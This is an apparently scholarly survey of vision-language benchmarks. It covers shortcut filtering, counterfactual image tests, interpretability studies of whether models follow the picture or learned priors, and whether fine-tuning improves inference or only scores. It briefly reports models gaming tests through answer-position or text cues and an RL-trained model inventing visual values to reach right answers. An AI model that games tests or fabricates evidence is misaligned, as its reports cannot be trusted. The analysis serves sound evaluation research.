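B-Clean, a filter from Asadi and colleagues, removes a question if any model answers it correctly without the image, however the model got the answer. The models used for filtering are the same ones being compared, and they then answer the remaining questions with images. An optional step trains a text-only model on the removed questions to find others like them, but Asadi and colleagues skipped it in their tests.

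With three models, the filter removed 802 of the 1,042 questions in *MicroVQA*, or 77.0%. Many of these may have been sound, because three models guessing independently among five options would remove 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of questions that had no shortcut. The models did better than random guessing, so some cues or knowledge must have helped them, but the filter removes a question whether a model answered it by luck or through a shortcut.

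The published counts allow a second comparison. If the three models' blind successes were unrelated to each other, their actual blind scores would predict how many questions the filter removes. If they relied on the same shortcuts, their successes would overlap and the filter would remove fewer:

| Benchmark | Removed if all three guess at random | Removed if blind successes are unrelated | Actually removed | GPT-5.1 with images, before and after |
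|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MicroVQA* | 48.8% | 79.0% | 77.0% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| *MedXpertQA-MM* | 48.8% | 82.3% | 74.3% | 65.5% → 41.1% |
| *MMMU-Pro* | 57.8% | 85.5% | 75.3% | 76.0% → 67.1% |

On *MicroVQA*, whether one model answered a question correctly was nearly unrelated to whether another did. This would fit weak cues in most of the questions, each ruling out an option or two, better than strong cues in a few questions. On *MMMU-Pro*, the models' correct answers overlapped more, as one would expect if the models had learned many of the same facts.

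GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned *MicroVQA*, below the 20% expected from random guessing. With only 240 questions, random guessing would produce a score this low about one time in 20, so the result is suggestive at most. But a low score is to be expected, because the filter kept only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. If the image doesn't change its answer, it gets the question wrong again. The filter therefore favours questions whose most plausible answer is wrong. Like the selection method for *MMDT*, it also tends to keep questions with mistakes in the answer key.

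Worse, the filter discards questions on which the image made a difference. With images, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 questions correctly, but only 37 of these were in the cleaned set. The filter removed the other 604. Without images, GPT-5.1 answered only 456 of all the removed questions correctly, so it got at least 148 questions wrong without the image and right with it. The filter removed these because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without the image.

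Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models used in the cleaning. They stress that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but both changes were small. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places each time, and their cleaned scores differed by about five questions on *MMMU-Pro* and ten on *MedXpertQA-MM*. A better filter would run each model several times and remove a question only if most of the models succeeded, as *MMMU-Pro* did.

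### Removing the question or fixing the order of the options

Shortcuts can also lie in the match between the picture and the options. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, tested for this in *PoVisLE*, a benchmark on Polish language and culture, by removing the question and leaving everything else. They also rotated the order of the options and gave credit only if the model chose correctly in every order, which reduces the score for random guessing to 0.4%. These are the multiple-choice results for four models from 2026:

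| Model | Complete | Without the question | Without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking mode | 65.9% | 56.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B, thinking mode | 64.1% | 51.8% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 47.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3% | 53.0% | 4.4% |

The models lost only 8–15 points without the question. Kołos and colleagues suggest that the right option may fit the picture best, or that the distractors are not equally plausible. The models did use the pictures, because removing those lowered their scores far more. But the small drop without the question means that a model can often choose correctly by recognising what is in the picture and finding the option that matches it, so the score is weak evidence that the model understood a subtle question.

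These results came even though the designers had already used this test while writing the benchmark. When models answered a multiple-choice question correctly more than about 60% of the time without seeing it, the designers reviewed it and wrote more plausible distractors, added options, or made it open-ended. Rewriting a question, unlike deleting it, keeps its subject in the benchmark, but here it left much of the problem in place.

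Another shortcut is the position of the right answer, which designers can guard against by rotating the options. In a 2026 test, researchers showed models objects made of small blocks and asked how many blocks there were. As a deliberate control, they offered five numbers and always put the right one third. Gemma4-31B scored 100% without any images by choosing the third option every time. Shuffling the options prevents this, but it might not be enough when the options are numbers. If the wrong answers lie evenly on both sides of the right one, a model can still pick the middle value.

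The picture can also give away the answer without the question. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, examined benchmarks that test whether models decline to answer when a picture lacks the necessary information. They trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from the picture alone or the question alone whether an item was answerable. On one type of item in the TUBench benchmark, the picture-only probe was right 99.7% of the time. The designers had made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, so the probe only had to detect a blank. For their own benchmark, He and Chen started with 30,386 candidate questions, kept the 8,357 that were hardest for a question-only probe, and then checked the unanswerable ones against the pictures. On the final 1,852 questions, both kinds of probe scored slightly below 50%, about the same as guessing.

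### Applying these methods to implication and counterfactual tests

The following applications are inferences from how the methods work, not published findings.

The most convincing way to remove shortcuts from an image implication test would be to add a second picture that has the same options but a different correct answer. For example, the *CII-Bench* cartoon about a wasteful mass signing could be paired with a picture of neighbours repairing old furniture together. For the second picture, the option that praises people for working towards a shared goal would be right and the satirical option wrong. A model that always chose the critical option would get at most one of the two pictures right. Artists would probably have to draw most of the second pictures, because searching through similar pictures would rarely turn up one that fits the same six options.

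The stress test could reveal whether the right options in *CII-Bench* or *II-Bench* tend to be critical, long or worded in a particular way. Questions about the same picture should stay in the same part of the split, or the model could carry an interpretation from one question to another. *CII-Bench* has 800 questions, so the model would train on only about 640 at a time, and a small gain would not prove that the text is free of patterns. Designers would also need to run a strong current model without the images, because much of what helps with cartoons is general knowledge that this training would not add.

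Pruning is a poor fit for these benchmarks. With six options, B-Clean with three models would remove 42% of sound questions through lucky guesses alone. The remaining cartoons would tend to have unexpected morals, so the test would underrate a model that interprets ordinary cartoons well. It would be better to rewrite the distractors so that several are critical and about the right subject. Testing models without the question text would reveal little if the question only asks what the picture implies, because the options already make the task clear. Rotating the options takes little effort and is worth doing in any case.

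Questions with a counterfactual premise are well suited to the stress test because many follow templates or come from a language model that repeats certain patterns. A text-only model might learn that a question about two birds flying away implies at least two birds to begin with. B-Clean would be useless for the yes/no questions in *C-VQA*, because three models guessing at random would cause it to remove 87.5% of them. Balanced pairs would work better. For example, two pictures could show different numbers of cats on a TV screen, both with the question "How many cats would there be if the TV was off?" Designers could also delete only the premise from each question and use items whose right answer stays the same as controls.

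Blind filters would find almost no shortcuts in altered pictures, because the usual answer is wrong by design. The stress test would find more. In *VLMBias*, for example, every altered animal has one extra leg, so a text-only model could learn to answer "5" most of the time. A multimodal model could learn to recognise the animal and add one to its usual number of legs, which no text-only test would catch. To block this shortcut, designers would need pictures of the same animal with three, four and five legs, all with the same question. A picture-only probe could then check whether the edits leave visible traces. If the probe could pick out the altered pictures from those traces, designers could put the four-legged animals through the same editing software, so that the traces no longer indicated the answer.

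## What happens inside a model when the image contradicts what it has learned?

Even a carefully built test records only a model's answer. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also check whether it represented a detail that it left out of its answer, such as a dog's fifth leg. In colour tests, they usually find that the model represented the colour in the image even when it answered with the wrong one. The evidence is weaker for counting, where models most often give the expected answer instead of the one the image shows.

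### Reading and altering activations

A model divides the picture and the question into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a few dozen layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its *activations*. *Attention heads* in each layer copy information from some tokens to others, and the model's answer comes from the activations of the last token. Researchers can train a *probe* to predict something from the activations, such as the colour of a banana. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not be using it. To find what affects the answer, researchers alter the activations partway through and let the model finish. They can copy in activations from a run with another picture or question (*patching*), switch off a head (*ablation*), or add numbers that push the model towards one kind of answer (*steering*). If the answer changes, the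 altered part can affect it, at least under these artificial conditions.

Outsiders can't do this with closed models, so the internal evidence comes from open ones, mostly with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

### Blue strawberries

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built a set of altered pictures called Visual CounterFact. For the colour pictures, they chose objects with one well-known colour, found a photograph of each on a white background, and changed the hue but not the texture or shading. For the size pictures, they took pairs of objects that differ at least tenfold in size and reversed the difference, so that a fly might be larger than a strawberry. The set has 575 altered colour pictures and 877 altered size pictures, plus the same numbers of ordinary ones.

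Each colour picture comes with two questions. For a blue strawberry, the answer to "What color is this strawberry?" is blue, and the answer to "What color are most strawberries?" is red. These are the colour results:

| Model | "This", ordinary picture | "This", altered picture | "Most", ordinary picture | "Most", altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B (2024) | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
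| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro-7B (2025) | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

When asked the colour of "this" strawberry, the models did almost as well on altered pictures as on ordinary ones, and most of their errors confused similar shades, such as gold and orange. They did much worse when asked about "most" strawberries, because they often gave the colour in the picture. With the five-legged dog, models make the opposite error and answer from what they have learned instead of from the picture.

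The team also converted the activations at each layer into the answer the model would have given if it had stopped there. When LLaVA-NeXT saw an altered picture and the "most" question, the usual colour often grew stronger in the middle and later layers before the visible colour overtook it. Golovanevsky and colleagues describe this shift from memory to vision as a general pattern, but their counts don't support that. The lead switched between the two colours at least once in 58% of LLaVA-NeXT's colour examples, 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's.

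To steer a model, the researchers averaged the difference between its activations for the "this" and "most" questions about the same altered pictures. They then added this difference to the last token's activations over several layers, using examples the model had originally got wrong. Steering towards the picture corrected 92.5% of the colour answers on average, and steering towards general knowledge corrected 53.4%. For size, the figures were 74.6% and 41.7%. Steering can therefore change which source the model relies on, and it works better towards the picture. However, because the difference comes from contrasting "this" with "most", it may represent how the model interprets the question more than a general preference for the picture or for learned knowledge.

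### Is the visible colour missing when the answer is wrong?

Models sometimes say that a blue banana is yellow. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They tested ten models from 2023 to 2025, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 493 of the colour pictures. A model's activations for the blue banana differed from those for an ordinary yellow one about as much when it preferred the usual colour as when it preferred the visible one, and probes detected the visible colour about equally well in both cases. If the model had failed to register the blue, the difference in activations should have been unusually small. The researchers conclude that the models register the colour but then choose the wrong answer.

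This is good evidence that models aren't simply blind to colour, but two of the study's other results prove less than they seem to. One is that a model's success rate depends strongly on how far the visible colour leads the usual one in the final layer, and hardly at all on how strongly the earlier layers register the visible colour. The study defines success as the visible colour leading in the final layer, so a strong link between success and the size of that lead is almost inevitable.

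The other result comes from patching, in which the researchers copied the activations of every token from a run with the yellow banana into a run with the blue one. This changed 60–84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one, and the image tokens accounted for most of the effect. But the copied activations came from a picture of a yellow banana, so the model may just have read the colour from them. The experiment shows which tokens carry the colour, but not that a prior overrode the visible colour.

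Patching only the last token changed 0–1% of answers. That could be a problem for the other studies of colour, which intervene at the last token, but they often do so in later layers, where the colour information has probably reached that token.

In the final layer, the visible colour was ahead of the learned colour for 58% of the pictures in the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 (2024) and for 75–96% in the other models. The 58% probably understates how often InternVL2 answers with the visible colour, because it did so 83.6% of the time in a later experiment on some of the pictures.

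### Heads that favour the picture or stored knowledge

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to find which attention heads affect whether a model follows the image or what it has learned. They had models complete sentences about strange scenes, such as "The wolf is howling at the" for a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" reached 26%. Across more than 400 scenes, the word that fits general knowledge remained more likely than the word that fits the picture in only 27% of cases for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma-3-12B.

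The team measured which word each head's output supported, then selected the 20 heads that most strongly favoured the picture and the 20 that most strongly favoured knowledge. In LLaVA-NeXT, which has 1,024 heads, the picture-favouring heads gave 61% of their attention to the image and the knowledge-favouring heads gave 29%. When the team reduced the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image and increased the knowledge-favouring heads' attention to the text, the knowledge word came out ahead in 74% of cases. The reverse change lowered that share to 16%.

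Two controls suggest that these heads matter specifically when the image conflicts with what the model has learned. Changing 100 random heads had little effect. Suppressing the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image did not change accuracy on ordinary questions about which objects a picture contains.

The intervention was extreme, though. It multiplies the heads' attention to the image by 1 − λ, which is −2 at the strongest setting, λ = 3, so the heads subtract visual information instead of contributing less of it. At this setting, the knowledge word fell on average from about third to thirty-first place among all possible next words. So the 74% measures how often the model ranked "moon" above "sun", and the model may often have ranked some other word above both.

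The overlap between datasets is more convincing. When Ortu and colleagues repeated the search on the colour pictures in Visual CounterFact, they found 13 of the same 20 picture-favouring heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 of the same 20 in Gemma-3. Two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average. Half of the knowledge-favouring heads were also the same.

### Does knowledge have to override vision?

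Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, propose that a model answers from the image by default, and answers from learned knowledge only when a small set of attention heads intervenes. They used the colour pictures from Visual CounterFact with slightly different questions, asking both "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" about the same picture.

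They first used patching to find heads that could change the answer. For example, if copying a head's activations from the "here" run into the "usually" run moves the answer from red towards blue, the head carries information that matters for the choice. They then removed these heads to test whether the model needs them. Each of the five models had between 8 and 24 such heads, or 1.6–3.8% of the total. Removing them changed 68–96% of the "usually" answers but only 0.8–7.5% of the "here" answers.

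The same approach worked on other strange scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and identified most of the same heads. Removing the heads selected on these scenes changed 38–59% of the "usually" answers and 4–14% of the "here" answers. These figures are rough because there were only 17 to 33 scenes per model.

One problem is that the researchers chose the heads by changing the question from "here" to "usually". Heads chosen this way might help the model follow the word "usually", and it would be no surprise that "usually" answers depend on them. As a check, the team chose heads again by keeping the question fixed and changing the picture. Each cell below gives the share of "usually" answers that changed when they removed the heads, then the share of "here" answers:

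| Model | Heads chosen by changing the question | Heads chosen by changing the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) | 84.9% / 1.4% | 1.4% / 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 68.4% / 2.4% | 0.5% / 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B (2024) | 75.0% / 7.5% | 3.8% / 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B (2024) | 95.9% / 0.8% | 35.7% / 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B (2024) | 88.7% / 1.7% | 25.7% / 1.8% |

Lietzow and colleagues reasonably point out that even 40.6% is well below 68%, so visual answers are harder to disrupt. But in three of the five models, the second method changes "here" answers more often than "usually" answers. Visual answers therefore seem to depend on particular heads too, as the results from Ortu and colleagues also suggest.

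The study also includes only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 of 467 per model. It therefore excludes the errors most relevant to the five-legged dog, such as calling a blue strawberry red in answer to the "here" question.

### Counting a rabbit's ears

*CounterCount* examines cases in which models give the usual answer rather than the one shown in the picture. It uses 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and the counts are mostly small. The main tests were run with reasoning turned off. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones across 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 (both 2026). In 77% of the errors, the model gave the usual count, much as in Vo and colleagues' tests. People answered 97.5% of the questions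 about altered pictures correctly. The highest-scoring model, Gemma-4-31B (2026), reached 64.6%, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 47.5%.

The researchers then tried several changes to find out why the models failed. The last two columns show the average effect on the altered pictures, in percentage points:

| Change | Models | Correct answers | Usual count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write "animal" instead of "parrot" in the question | 16 | almost none | almost none |
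| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that the counts may be unrealistic | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Allow reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increase attention to the parts to be counted | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Removing the animal's name made no difference, so the picture alone seems enough to trigger the expectation. Blurring the rest of the picture helped a little, perhaps because it made the animal harder to recognise, but the blurring also shows the model where to look.

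To measure attention, the researchers marked the region containing the parts to be counted. Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) gave this region 35.2% more attention when it answered correctly than when it didn't, and Gemma-3-4B (2025) gave it 19.6% more. The extra attention may not have caused the correct answers, because clearly visible parts might both attract attention and be easier to count. A better test is to increase the attention directly, which raised accuracy in all 14 open models by 0.9 to 5.8 points.

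*CounterCount* concludes that the models already have the visual evidence but underuse it. The gains support this for a small share of the pictures. These gains are also upper limits, because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model, and about half of those settings hid the rest of the picture from the selected heads. Even with the best settings, most errors remained. In those cases, either the models need a different kind of help to use the evidence, or they never produced a usable count.

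### Why do colour and counting differ?

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, the same small models relied on the picture for colour and on the usual answer for number, so the contrast doesn't come only from testing different models. Several explanations are possible, and they could all be partly right.

**Counting is harder than naming a colour.** In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the right answer was two and 20% when it was seven or more. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when the misleading number came from the prompt. When asked to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three, models often corrected the number, but they followed the prompt more often as the number of objects grew. This suggests that models rely on other information when they are unsure of a count. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation,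 because models also did badly when the right answer was zero or one.

**Changes in count provide less visual evidence.** An extra leg is a smaller change than a new colour, and a missing leg leaves nothing to see. In *CounterCount*, models gave the usual count for 64–67% of the pictures with parts removed, but for only 22–36% of those with parts added. This difference explains the low scores for counts of zero and one, which mostly involve missing parts, and it fits the attention results.

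**The expectation is stronger.** A model has probably seen unripe strawberries and toy elephants in many colours, but very few dogs with five legs. Models gave the usual count for 73% of the altered pictures of bugs and 9% of the altered pictures of houses and similar buildings, perhaps because insects have a fixed number of legs, while houses vary in how many chimneys they have. But insect legs are also thin and numerous, so this comparison can't show whether the models erred because of a strong expectation or because the legs were hard to count. None of these studies measured how strong each expectation was before the model saw the picture.

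Differences in question wording probably explain little of the gap. The colour studies contrast what is "here" with what is usual, which might prompt a model to look at the image. But the counting questions also ask about "this" animal, and the explicit warning raised accuracy by only 4.3 points.

The three models answered 82–94% of Visual CounterFact's direct questions about altered sizes correctly, although comparing two objects takes more work than naming a colour. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked which object was smaller instead of which was bigger, agreement with the original results fell to 48–54%. The size results may therefore not count against the first explanation, since some models may have been reacting to the word "bigger" instead of comparing the objects.

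Researchers could help separate these explanations by removing the heads that Lietzow and colleagues identified, then asking the model to count the legs in a picture of a three-legged dog. If the answer changed from four to three, the model must have had a usable count that its knowledge was overriding. If it changed to a random number, the problem would lie in the counting.

Larger models may also behave differently. The visible colour was ahead in the final layer for 75% of the pictures in Qwen2-VL-7B and 96% in the 72-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on *CounterCount* rose with size in most open model families, though it fell in Gemma-3.

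### When there is no image to contradict

When the image is missing, nothing contradicts what the model expects to see. Asadi and colleagues found that models then sometimes describe pictures they never received. *Mirage Probes* proposes that this behaviour is two separate failures. In the first, *textual bias*, the model works out an answer from the wording of the question. In the second, a *spurious image*, the model's activations represent visual content that isn't there, and it answers as if it had seen it.

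The researchers ran Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B (both 2025) with and without the pictures. They labelled a response to a picture as a "mirage" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and as a "non-mirage" if the model objected that the picture was missing. They rephrased the questions to find pairs of responses to the same picture with different labels. Probes trained on these pairs predicted the label from the model's activations with 57–75% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses did 1 to 13 points worse in every comparison, so the activations contain some information that the wording doesn't.

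The evidence for two separate failures comes from comparing three benchmarks. GPT-5-mini judged whether each question needed its picture. The researchers also measured how much reading the question raised the logarithm of the probability that Ovis gave to the right answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?":

| Benchmark | Mirages on questions that need the picture | Effect of reading the question | Probe accuracy, Ovis / Qwen |
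|---|---|---|---|
| *VQA-RAD* | 98% | −0.41 | 75.0% / 72.0% |
| *MMMU-Pro* | 58% | +1.20 | 65.0% / 57.8% |
| *MedXpertQA* | 50% | +0.30 | 68.0% / 57.2% |

On *VQA-RAD*, the questions did not help Ovis find the right answer, yet the models often responded the same way with and without the scan. Textual bias doesn't explain this well, so the researchers suggest spurious images as the explanation. They attribute the lower probe accuracy on the other two benchmarks to a mixture of textual bias and spurious images.

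A simpler possibility is that the models were guessing confidently. *VQA-RAD* also differs from the others in format, with yes/no and free-form questions instead of multiple choice, which could affect the probes. If the two failures leave different traces, mirages should be easier to detect when questions that need the picture are separated from those that don't. Probes trained on each group alone reached only 58–61%, which counts against the proposal.

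The abstract of *Mirage Probes* presents the two failures as a finding, but the paper's conclusion calls them a hypothesis that still needs testing through interventions. Distinguishing the two failures would matter for choosing a remedy, because rewriting the questions can remove clues in the text but would not stop a model from inventing visual content. Preventing that would probably require changing the model itself.

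## Does training on these tasks improve inference or only test performance?

Training can raise a benchmark score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to test. For example, training a small model on template questions raised its VSI-Bench score almost as much without the videos as with them. Fine-tuning on *WhatIfVis* was more encouraging because it also helped with kinds of conflict not in the training set.

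If training improves inference, the gains should carry over to new images, other question formats, and pictures with changed or hidden evidence, whereas they should shrink in these cases if training only improves test performance. Researchers can also train a second model on the same questions without the pictures. If the second model improves just as much, the first may have learned nothing from the pictures.

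Training models on image metaphors has improved their performance in formats they weren't trained on, but nobody has shown that these gains come from the pictures. The evidence is better for training on altered pictures, though mostly on tasks simpler than interpreting a cartoon.

### True-or-false statements about metaphors

*MetaphorStar* (2026) is a family of models that Zhang and colleagues trained on pictures from *II-Bench*. For each picture, GPT-4.1 (2025) used a written description and the human explanation of the implied meaning to write roughly 5 to 10 statements, some true and some false. Some statements are about the metaphor and others only about what is visible. People checked the statements, which total 14,099.

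The team then trained Qwen2.5-VL models (2025) by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes five replies to each statement, software scores them, and training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely. Half of the score is for the right answer and half for following the required format. If all five replies get the same score, the model learns nothing from that statement.

The main models trained on only 984 statements about 100 images. The true/false test has 492 statements about 50 other images. The multiple-choice and written tests use the 50 English images from *Let Androids Dream*, which are probably the same ones:

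| Model | True/false | Multiple choice | Written answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 28% | 46% | 2.34 |
| – about 100 statements | 48% | 64% | 3.04 |
| – 984 statements | 70% | 74% | 3.22 |
| – 13,607 statements | 84% | 74% | 3.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, untrained | 56% | 62% | 3.08 |
| – 984 statements | 74% | 78% | 3.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 58% | 76% | 3.82 |

(The paper gives the size of the smallest set in images, but its other figures suggest that it means statements.)

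The true/false score probably counts an image only if the model judges all of its roughly ten statements correctly, which would explain why 28% looks worse than guessing. If mistakes were unrelated to each other, a score of 28% would mean getting about 88% of individual statements right, and 70% would mean about 96%. The improvement per statement would therefore be much smaller than the improvement in the score.

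The multiple-choice results are better evidence of inference, because the model did not train on that format. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 14 more of the 50 questions correctly, a gain of 28 percentage points that is unlikely to be chance. But 18 of those points came from the smallest training set, which had only a hundred statements. That is too few to teach a model much about cultural conventions, so the training probably helped it use knowledge it already had, or just respond in a more suitable way. Increasing the training set from 984 statements to 13,607 added 14 points on true/false questions and none on multiple choice, as one would expect if the model was mostly learning the true/false test.

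Zhang and colleagues also say that the largest model "significantly outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro on true/false questions. The difference is eight images out of 50, which could be due to chance, and on multiple choice the models differ by one question.

### Did the gains come from the pictures?

The test images are separate from the training images but come from the same benchmark, so the explanations behind both sets of statements probably follow similar patterns of interpretation. The separation may also be incomplete. *MetaphorStar* counts 1,434 images in *II-Bench*, but that is the number of questions. Some images have more than one question, so some may appear twice. Unless the team split the data by image, the full set used for training may include some of the test images.

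The statements could also contain textual cues, because GPT-4.1 wrote them from text. False statements might be more sweeping, for example, or more likely to praise what a cartoon shows. Zhang and colleagues report no blind baseline before or after training, and they didn't train a comparison model without the pictures.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry questions, once with the real diagrams and once with a plain grey image in place of each diagram, then tested both versions with real diagrams. Accuracy started at 17.5%. Training with real diagrams raised it by 23.8 points, and training with grey images raised it by 12.5 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey images produced 78% of the gain from real diagrams.

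When the researchers removed the diagrams from the test, neither 3-billion-parameter version gained more than 4 points over the untrained model. The version trained on grey images therefore needed diagrams during the test to benefit from its training, even though it had seen none while training. Testing a finished model without images can't reveal whether it needed them in training, so *MetaphorStar* needs both a blind test and a version trained on grey images. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) also describes cases in which a model trained by reinforcement learning reached the right answer with a blank image, sometimes by inventing the values it should have read from the picture.

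The same doubt applies to the claim that learning metaphors improves visual reasoning in general. The 7-billion-parameter *MetaphorStar* model gained about 3 points on average across ten reasoning benchmarks and 0.3 across 14 tests of general visual understanding. Reinforcement learning on other questions might have produced similar gains. The largest gain, 16.2 points for the 32-billion-parameter model on MMMU, is doubtful because before this training the model scored 33.6%, while one a tenth of its size scored 42.3%. Without MMMU, the 32-billion-parameter model's average gain in reasoning falls from 2.9 points to 1.4. Both models lost 1 to 2 points on HallusionBench, which tests for errors caused by visual illusions and for answers that rely on language instead of the picture.

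*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mainly improved reasoning and its connection to the visual input. Higher benchmark scores after training did not reliably mean better vision.

### Why did worked examples hurt?

Developers often begin with *supervised training*, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 984 answers written by Claude 3.7 (2025):

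| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | True/false | Multiple choice | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 46% | 2.34 |
| Worked answers | 42% | 28% | 3.34 |
| Worked answers, then reinforcement learning | 56% | 28% | 3.66 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 70% | 74% | 3.22 |

They attribute the poor results to a loss of variety. The model's average uncertainty about its next word fell from 1.33 to 0.30 when it was trained to imitate the worked answers, and stayed there during reinforcement learning. If the five replies to a statement are nearly identical, scoring them gives little basis for preferring one over another.

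This explains why reinforcement learning helped less afterwards, but not why multiple-choice accuracy had already fallen from 46% to 28%. The model may have learned a fixed way of judging statements that didn't suit questions with six options. The published scores don't separate wrong choices from replies in the wrong format.

The result was the opposite for written answers, where the model that used both methods scored highest. Zhang and colleagues dismiss that score because, they say, the model produced long answers with contradictory interpretations, which GPT-4o wrongly rated as deep. This is plausible, but GPT-4o also gave the 32-billion-parameter model the 3.94 that they present as a success. Accepting one score and dismissing the other would require human judges to compare the answers.

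### Missing context or missing inference?

A model may fail to interpret a cartoon because it lacks a fact or because it can't work out what the facts imply. Zhang and Niu write the probability of an interpretation *y* given an image *x* as a sum over possible background contexts *c*:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) *p*(*c* | *x*)

The second factor is the chance of bringing the right context to mind, such as the pun on the sign that banned "colourful fowl". The first is the chance of interpreting the image correctly once that context is available. Their method, *Let Androids Dream*, tries to supply the context without any training:

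1. **Perception:** the model describes the image in a paragraph and reduces this to seven keywords, including the emotion, subject and rhetorical devices.
2. **Search:** it writes five questions about the keywords and rates its confidence in answering each from 1 to 5. It answers from memory if the rating is above 3, and otherwise usually searches the web. It then condenses the three most relevant answers into a summary.
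3. **Reasoning:** it answers the original question using the image, description, keywords and summary.

The search engine never receives the image or the answer options, and the team excluded the benchmarks' own web pages.

The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini (2024) rose from 44% to 74% on the 50 English questions and from 42% to 52% on the 50 Chinese ones. The English gain is hard to attribute to chance (rough 95% interval 12 to 48 points, p = 0.002), but the Chinese gain could be zero (−9 to 29 points, p = 0.32). On the full benchmarks, the method raised accuracy from 63.5% to 81.2% on *II-Bench* and from 35.6% to 53.8% on *CII-Bench*. Both gains are about 18 points, with margins of error of only 3 and 5 points respectively.

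Without the search stage, GPT-4o-mini already reached 68% in English, so 24 of the 30 points came without any outside information. In Chinese it reached only 44%. This might mean that the model lacked cultural knowledge, but the remaining 8 points are just four questions. A more detailed comparison used Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 46.0% | 40.0% |
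| All the metaphor instructions in one prompt | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Separate perception and reasoning stages | 54.7% | 44.0% |
| – with search questions answered from memory | 56.7% | 44.7% |
| – with web search where needed | 64.0% | 46.0% |

Putting all the instructions in one prompt didn't help in English, so the gain seems to come from dividing the work into stages. Web access then added 7.3 points in English, or fewer than four questions. Zhang and Niu use "missing context" both for facts that a model lacks and for knowledge that it has but doesn't use. Failing to use knowledge could just as well count as a failure of inference, and it seems to explain most of GPT-4o-mini's English gain. Giving a model the relevant fact directly, such as the pun on the bird sign, would distinguish the two cases.

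Extra facts can also improve a model's multiple-choice answers without improving its written interpretations. Adding the search service Perplexity to GPT-4o raised its English multiple-choice score from 74% to 80%, but its written answers got slightly worse in English and much worse in Chinese (3.76 to 3.28). *Let Androids Dream* improved both kinds of answer, raising GPT-4o-mini's written score in English from 2.98 to 4.02. Part of that gain may come from its keywords, which cover emotion and rhetorical devices, because the marking scheme rewards both. Zhang and Niu didn't test the last stage without the image or with another image's summary, so it isn't clear how much the final answers depend on the image.

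### Training with the evidence hidden

Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DeFacto*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to stop answering when the picture no longer contains the evidence. They call a picture with hidden evidence "counterfactual", although it doesn't contradict anything the model knows. For a question such as "What does his shirt say?", software locates the shirt and produces three training items:

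- **The original picture:** the model earns a reward for the right answer and for marking the shirt as its evidence.
- **The shirt covered:** the right answer is "unknown". Giving the shirt's actual wording costs more than a wrong guess, because the model can't have read it.
- **Other areas covered:** the model should answer normally. This stops it from learning that any covered patch means "unknown".

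The trained model beat the original on all 15 benchmarks in the main comparison, by 0.6 to 17.7 points. Some of the training pictures came from the same datasets as the tests, including VQAv2 and *DocVQA*. The ablations, which add one part of the training at a time, give a more complicated picture:

| Training | VQAv2 | *DocVQA* | *TextVQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 92.0% | 79.1% |
| Supervised, original pictures only | 61.2% | 51.9% | 56.0% |
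| Supervised, with covered pictures | 66.5% | 84.3% | 73.0% |
| – plus reinforcement learning for right answers | 70.4% | 85.4% | 72.8% |
| – plus rewards for "unknown" and for marking evidence | 72.1% | 94.0% | 82.9% |

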